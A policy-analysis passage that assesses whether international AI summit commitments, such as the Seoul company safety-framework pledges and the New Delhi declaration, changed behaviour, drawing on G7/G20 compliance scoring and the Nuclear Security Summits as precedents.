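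The third question always involves some guesswork, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the summit, but some comparisons help. If the signatories were already doing what they promised, the summit probably added little. If they did much more than similar parties who made no promise, it may have added something, though the parties most eager to act are also the most likely to sign. A rush of activity just before the deadline is a good sign that the deadline affected at least the timing.

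A promise that nobody has carried out has changed nothing, however well it does on the other questions, so the answers can't be added up to give a mark out of five.

### Easy promises and good records

For decades after the Second World War, few scholars studied whether states keep their agreements. *Compliance with International Agreements* (Simmons, 1998) attributes this to the dominance of realism, which explains world politics mainly through power. Many later studies found that states mostly comply even though nobody punishes them for breaking agreements. The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes concluded that a state that breaks an agreement has usually misread an ambiguous text, lacked the means to comply or faced unexpected economic or social changes. They argued that such a state needs help, clearer procedures and more openness rather than punishment.

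Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, suspected that states had a good record of keeping international agreements because the agreements were easy to keep. They imagine a school board member who has cut the music budget and wants to know if it did any harm. She counts the wrong notes at fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and finds about the same number in both. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces. States also choose what they agree to, and they rarely spend years negotiating an agreement that they expect everybody to break.

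To correct for this, Downs and colleagues measure an agreement's depth by how much it requires states to change what they would otherwise have done. In their example, two states would each charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if a state that cheats can expect two rounds of retaliation. Even with permanent retaliation, the deepest cut that holds is about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. AI summits have no agreed retaliation, so on this model their promises of restraint will last only if they ask for very little.

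The argument applies to agreements to give up something that benefits each state but harms the group, as in the racing game. Governments that agree on a common format for testing AI models have much less reason to cheat, so full compliance would not show that the agreement was trivial. The agreement could still have saved everyone years of arguing. Interpreting a compliance rate therefore requires knowing how tempting it was to break the promise.

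### What the G7 and G20 scores measure

The longest record of whether governments keep their summit promises comes from the University of Toronto, where a group of scholars and students has scored the G7 every year since 1996. A sister group does the same for the G20. Both work from public documents and news reports.

Wu and Kaur (2025), in *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report*, define a commitment as a specific, public and collectively agreed promise of future action towards a target. They found 174 in the Rio declaration and assessed 13. The group chooses commitments that reflect the breadth of the agenda and the host's priorities, but it also requires that researchers can measure performance and that members can comply to some degree within a year. Each member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to comply or doing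 the opposite. An average score S then becomes a percentage:

P = 50 × (S + 1)

A member that starts work on every promise and finishes none averages 0, which the formula converts to 50%. The G20's average for Rio was +0.40, or 70%. The members could have reached that by fully keeping 40% of their promises and only starting on the rest, a less impressive record than "70% compliance" suggests.

*2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) assessed 20 of the 148 commitments from the 2025 G7 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, and found average compliance of 80%. The previous four summits had final scores between 90% and 96%. The summit volume *G7 France* reports a longer-run G7 average of 78%, and 74% for the 22 digital commitments assessed. These figures are high for promises that nobody enforces.

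| What the G7 leaders promised in 2025 | Average score |
|---|---|
| Enhance border management and enforcement | 100% |
| Take actions that support biological diversity | 100% |
| Sustain investment in AI adoption by small firms | 88% |
| Explore all options to put pressure on Russia | 81% |
| Develop a roadmap for standards-based markets in critical minerals | 31% |

Any government with border guards can report some improvement within a year, and all eight members, including the EU, got full marks for it. The minerals roadmap was a definite product for which the members had to work out minimum criteria, and it scored lowest of the twenty. One roadmap is weak evidence, but this is the pattern that Downs and colleagues would expect.

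The scores are more useful for judging the effect of a change of government. Joe Biden agreed to the Rio commitments in November 2024, two months before he left office. Under Donald Trump, the United States then scored 27% on them, the lowest of any G20 member, with −1 on eight of the thirteen. It scored 73% on the Kananaskis commitments, which Trump agreed to himself. The two lists cover different subjects, and Argentina and Russia scored only 42% on the Rio list without changing governments. Still, the 46-point gap is hard to explain without the election.

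Neither group tries to estimate what members would have done without a summit. They could come closer by scoring members' actions in the year before the summit against the same promises. If governments had already scored 90% for enhancing their borders, the 100% would be little evidence that the summit changed anything. The extra scoring would add work for the researchers, though, who are volunteers and whose latest G20 report already runs to 1,554 pages.

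### The Nuclear Security Summits

A better precedent for the AI summits is four meetings on nuclear terrorism, which Barack Obama proposed in Prague in 2009. They were held in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. Their main aim was to keep highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the ingredients of a nuclear bomb, away from terrorists. Like the AI summits, they were not based on a treaty, and the host chose which countries to invite, 47 at first and 53 at the largest meetings.

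Every nuclear security summit issued a communiqué by consensus, but much of the substance was in separate pledges. Each leader was expected to bring a "house gift", a pledge of action by their own country. From 2012, groups of countries also offered "gift baskets", joint pledges that went further than the communiqué. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance* lists 13 baskets in 2012, 14 in 2014 and 21 in 2016. These separate pledges meant that a reluctant government could sign the communiqué without holding back the others. India did not attempt a similar arrangement with its declaration in New Delhi.

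The total number of house gifts depends on how finely promises are split, and the completion rate may too. *The Nuclear Security Summits* (Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, 2018) counts more than 935 commitments, an average of 18 per country. The White House's *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2016) counts just over 260 national commitments from the first three summits, of which countries had implemented more than three-quarters, and nearly 90 new ones in 2016. Both counts also rely on governments' own reports. Kutchesfahani and colleagues relied mainly on national progress reports, did not check whether countries had carried out the gift baskets, and sent their drafts to the embassies for comment. Before the 2012 summit, governments had rejected a common reporting form that would have made the reports easier to compare.

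The removal of uranium is easier to verify than a pledge to improve training. Kutchesfahani and colleagues list fourteen countries that got rid of their last highly enriched uranium between December 2010 and August 2017. In the same report, Laura Holgate, Obama's sherpa for the nuclear security summits, writes that 22 countries still have weapons-usable material, down from more than 50. That comparison overstates the summits' effect, because the figure of more than 50 dates from an earlier period and the United States had been helping other countries remove material since the 1990s.

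The list of fourteen also gives some idea of what would have happened anyway. Five countries (Austria, Ghana, Jamaica, Serbia and Uzbekistan) did not attend the summits, so a country could evidently give up its uranium without them. Three of the nine that attended finished in the month of a summit (Mexico and Ukraine in March 2012, and Argentina in April 2016), and none of the other five did. Such a cluster would be unlikely by chance. The summits clearly affected when countries finished, and probably persuaded some to finish that would otherwise have put it off.

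Timing mattered a good deal for Ukraine, which promised in 2010 to give up four bombs' worth of uranium and had none left on its territory by the time Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

The summits also helped to bring a treaty amendment into force. In 2005, governments had agreed to extend the convention on protecting nuclear material beyond international transport to domestic storage and use. The amendment needed 101 ratifications and got them just before the last summit. By 2018, 47 of the 53 countries that had attended had ratified it, compared with roughly half of the rest of the world. But many of the countries that attended had nuclear industries, so they had more reason to ratify anyway.

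Some of this has lasted. The amendment remains in force, and a country that has shipped its uranium away would find it hard to get more unnoticed. The promises that needed continued effort have done worse. The 2016 summit produced five action plans for existing organisations, including the UN and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and a contact group of officials. The Obama administration (2016) assigned this group to assess whether countries were implementing their commitments. Two years later, Holgate wrote that momentum had slowed and that working-level officials often seemed to have forgotten what their leaders had pledged. She was also disappointed by the IAEA's ministerial meetings, which were supposed to continue the practice of bringing pledges.

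The summits do worst on the fifth question. Most of the world's nuclear material belongs to military programmes, which the amendment does not cover. Russia, which has more highly enriched uranium than any other country, did not attend the 2016 summit and, according to Holgate, later tried to undermine anything that could be seen as a summit legacy. The series did well with countries that had a few kilograms in a research reactor and little use for them, but much less well with Russia.

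### How AI differs

A government that owns a research reactor can order its fuel removed, while governments at an AI summit depend on a few companies to act. A nuclear summit could also make progress one country at a time, because each stockpile eliminated left terrorists with one fewer to steal from. In AI, even if all but one of the leading developers adopt good safeguards, the last one can still release a dangerous model.

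AI commitments are also hard to verify because there is no material to weigh. Inspectors can confirm that a shipment of uranium has left a country, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing. A company that tightens its safeguards in March can also loosen them in June.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) argues that AI is easier to count than this suggests. Training the largest models takes huge, visible data centres and advanced chips. Many steps in the supply chain for those chips have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each item on the control list for nuclear goods. International governance of frontier AI could therefore focus on the five or ten biggest companies, using chip registers and data centre audits.

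This works for some promises. If governments promised to report every data centre above a certain size, outsiders could check with satellite images and electricity bills. But a count of chips indicates only roughly how large a model someone could train. It doesn't show whether the finished model would help a terrorist or whether its developer tested it properly. Belfield also assumes that progress will keep requiring more computing power, and acknowledges that his proposals would be much less appealing if it didn't. No AI summit host has yet asked guests for such a promise, although it would be the closest equivalent to a shipment of uranium.

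### Three results from the AI summits

The table applies the five questions to the scientific report from Bletchley, the companies' pledges from Seoul and the declaration from New Delhi.

| Question | Scientific report | Seoul company pledges | New Delhi declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific and dated? | Yes: a named chair and a document for each summit | Yes: a safety framework by the Paris summit | No: no targets or deadlines |
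| Carried out? | Yes: two full editions so far | Partly: 10 of the first 16 companies around the deadline | Nobody can tell |
| Would it have happened anyway? | Probably not with a panel of government nominees | Partly: three companies already had frameworks | Probably, since it asks for so little |
| Survived a change? | Yes, though the United States withdrew its support | Partly: four large companies loosened their promises to pause | Geneva will be the first test |
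| Bound those who matter? | No: it only informs them | Yes, but each sets its own thresholds | No: governments only "take note" |

The Seoul pledges are the most instructive of the three because the companies could fail to keep them and several did, though trackers disagree about how many. METR found that ten of the sixteen companies had published a framework by about the time of the Paris summit. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog organisation, found that ten of the sixteen had failed to keep some part of the promise, including Meta and xAI, which are among METR's ten. The counts differ because METR recorded whether a document existed, while the Midas Project also checked whether it contained everything the companies had agreed to. The Midas Project gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B− for Anthropic. Both counts can be accurate, so the summit's defenders and critics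 can each cite one that supports their view.

Some of this would probably have happened without Seoul. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, notes that the pledges drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. The summit could therefore have prompted at most seven of the original sixteen signatories to publish by the deadline, though it may also have hurried Google DeepMind, whose framework came out four days before the summit opened. All twelve companies that METR lists as having published by the end of 2025 had signed the pledge, but a company that already planned to publish had every reason to sign. The strongest evidence that Seoul made a difference is that a group of frameworks appeared in the days before the Paris summit, much as Mexico and Ukraine gave up their uranium in the month of a nuclear summit.

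The companies promised to act on their frameworks as well as publish them, and it is much harder to establish whether they have acted. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for having outsiders check, and reports that Anthropic and G42 have committed to commission such reviews. Outside checks are needed more now that companies have rewritten their promises. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in its first framework to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) loosened this promise, but it also has a section on external review of the company's risk reports. Reviewers may therefore get better access to the company but have a weaker promise to hold it to.

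The scientific report fails only on the last question. It could hardly have passed, because it makes no recommendations by design and can change conduct only through its readers. Good evidence of such a change would be a law that borrows its definitions or a company that adds a test because of it. The most promising lead so far is an anonymous claim that its risk categories appear in Chinese AI law.

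Complying with the New Delhi declaration shows little, because no government could break it. Hickok and colleagues point out that it has no mechanism to track the voluntary commitments that governments took note of. A fair test would be whether the two playbooks and the shared collections of tools exist by the Geneva summit, and whether any ministry outside India is using them. If the declaration's real purpose was to keep the United States and China in the same series of summits, whether both attend in Geneva will matter more than the playbooks.

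### Ceremony or substance

Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, published just after the meeting, makes the most forceful case against the summits. It argues that France ignored what Bletchley and Seoul began and promoted its own start-ups, while the heads of AI companies were predicting human-level AI within a few years. It describes this as a "pantomime of progress" and calls for an end to non-binding commitments. Summits could waste time and also reduce the pressure on ministers to do anything difficult, since attending lets them tell voters that they are dealing with AI.

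The governments did let the thresholds lapse, but several companies published their frameworks the week of the Paris summit to meet a deadline set in Seoul. Judging the series by that week is also harsh, because it was probably the low point for anyone concerned with safety.

The claim that ceremony replaces action needs evidence that governments would have done more without the summits, and there is little sign of this. The ministers in Seoul had not been working on thresholds before they promised to, so the summit did not displace any work already under way. The summits did not stop lawmakers either. GovAI observes that the frameworks companies had voluntarily promised became a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the EU. The laws might still have been stricter if they had not built on the companies' frameworks, and nothing in the record rules that out.

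The White House's account of the nuclear summits gives the best reply. It says the summits got leaders' personal attention, gave countries a regular event at which they had to announce something, and built relationships that could help with later work. Supporters of the AI summits could add that governments now share a vocabulary for AI. The White House was praising its own project, so each of these benefits needs checking.

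The best evidence that summits change behavior comes from the deadlines they create. Countries finished removing uranium, and companies finished writing frameworks, shortly before a summit. But a deadline works only if someone at the next summit asks whether it was met.

Shared vocabulary is a real change, but it is easily lost. California's frontier AI law uses much the same vocabulary as the Seoul pledge. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that leaders at the G7 summit in Evian agreed on data sharing and on common standards for assessing AI models. Some of this language would have spread anyway, since METR was promoting it before Bletchley. However, the New Delhi declaration does not mention risk, and the British and American institutes have both dropped "safety" from their names.

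The claim that summits leave officials with contacts they can use in a crisis has the best precedent in other fields but the least support in AI. When the financial crisis came in 2008, the G20's finance ministers had been meeting for nine years, and G20 leaders could build on that. The *G20@20 Review* (2025), by South Africa's G20 Presidency, covers the period since then. It found that the group had delivered in global crises but had grown less effective in recent years, according to Business Report (2025). It attributed the decline to geopolitical tensions, an overcrowded agenda and weak continuity between presidencies.

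The AI summits have all three problems, and they have no finance ministers who meet several times a year. The US–China talks of 2026 relied on contacts from trade negotiations instead. The government testers who have run joint exercises probably have the most useful contacts of anyone in the series. If several countries had to examine the same dangerous model quickly, they could turn to these testers first, but China is not part of the group.

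### Keeping an independent record

Answering the second question about a promise requires a list of who promised what. The summit series has no staff to keep one, so outsiders have begun to. METR and the Midas Project track the companies that made promises at Seoul. After New Delhi, Partnership on AI promised to track the commitments from all the summits, past and future, and report where each one stands. In *Building Momentum*, the group planned to discuss progress at this year's AI for Good summit and the UN dialogue. It also announced regular calls, starting in the spring, to gather advice for the Swiss hosts.

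Partnership on AI's plan is welcome because nobody else has offered to cover the governments' promises as well as the companies'. But Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the organisation in 2016, and it would be grading those of them that signed in Seoul. The results could still be fair, though a company is unlikely to welcome a failing grade from an organisation it helped set up. The simplest safeguard is to publish the evidence for each judgement, so that the Midas Project or anyone else can grade the same promise differently and readers can see why.

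AI summits could also copy some habits from older summits. The Toronto researchers publish their scoring rules and invite corrections. The G20 Research Group has also begun to compare the G20's official review with its own compliance data, which is a useful check on any forum that assesses itself. Countries brought written reports on their earlier pledges to the nuclear summits, though each used its own format. The common form that governments rejected in 2012 would have made those reports far more useful, and Switzerland could propose one to its guests with little effort.

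A tracker could also improve on all of these by recording the starting point. If Partnership on AI noted before June 2027 what each government and company was already doing about the subjects on the Geneva agenda, anyone could later compare that with what they did afterwards. This would take a few weeks of work before the summit but would be nearly impossible a year later, because people tend to remember having planned their actions from the start.
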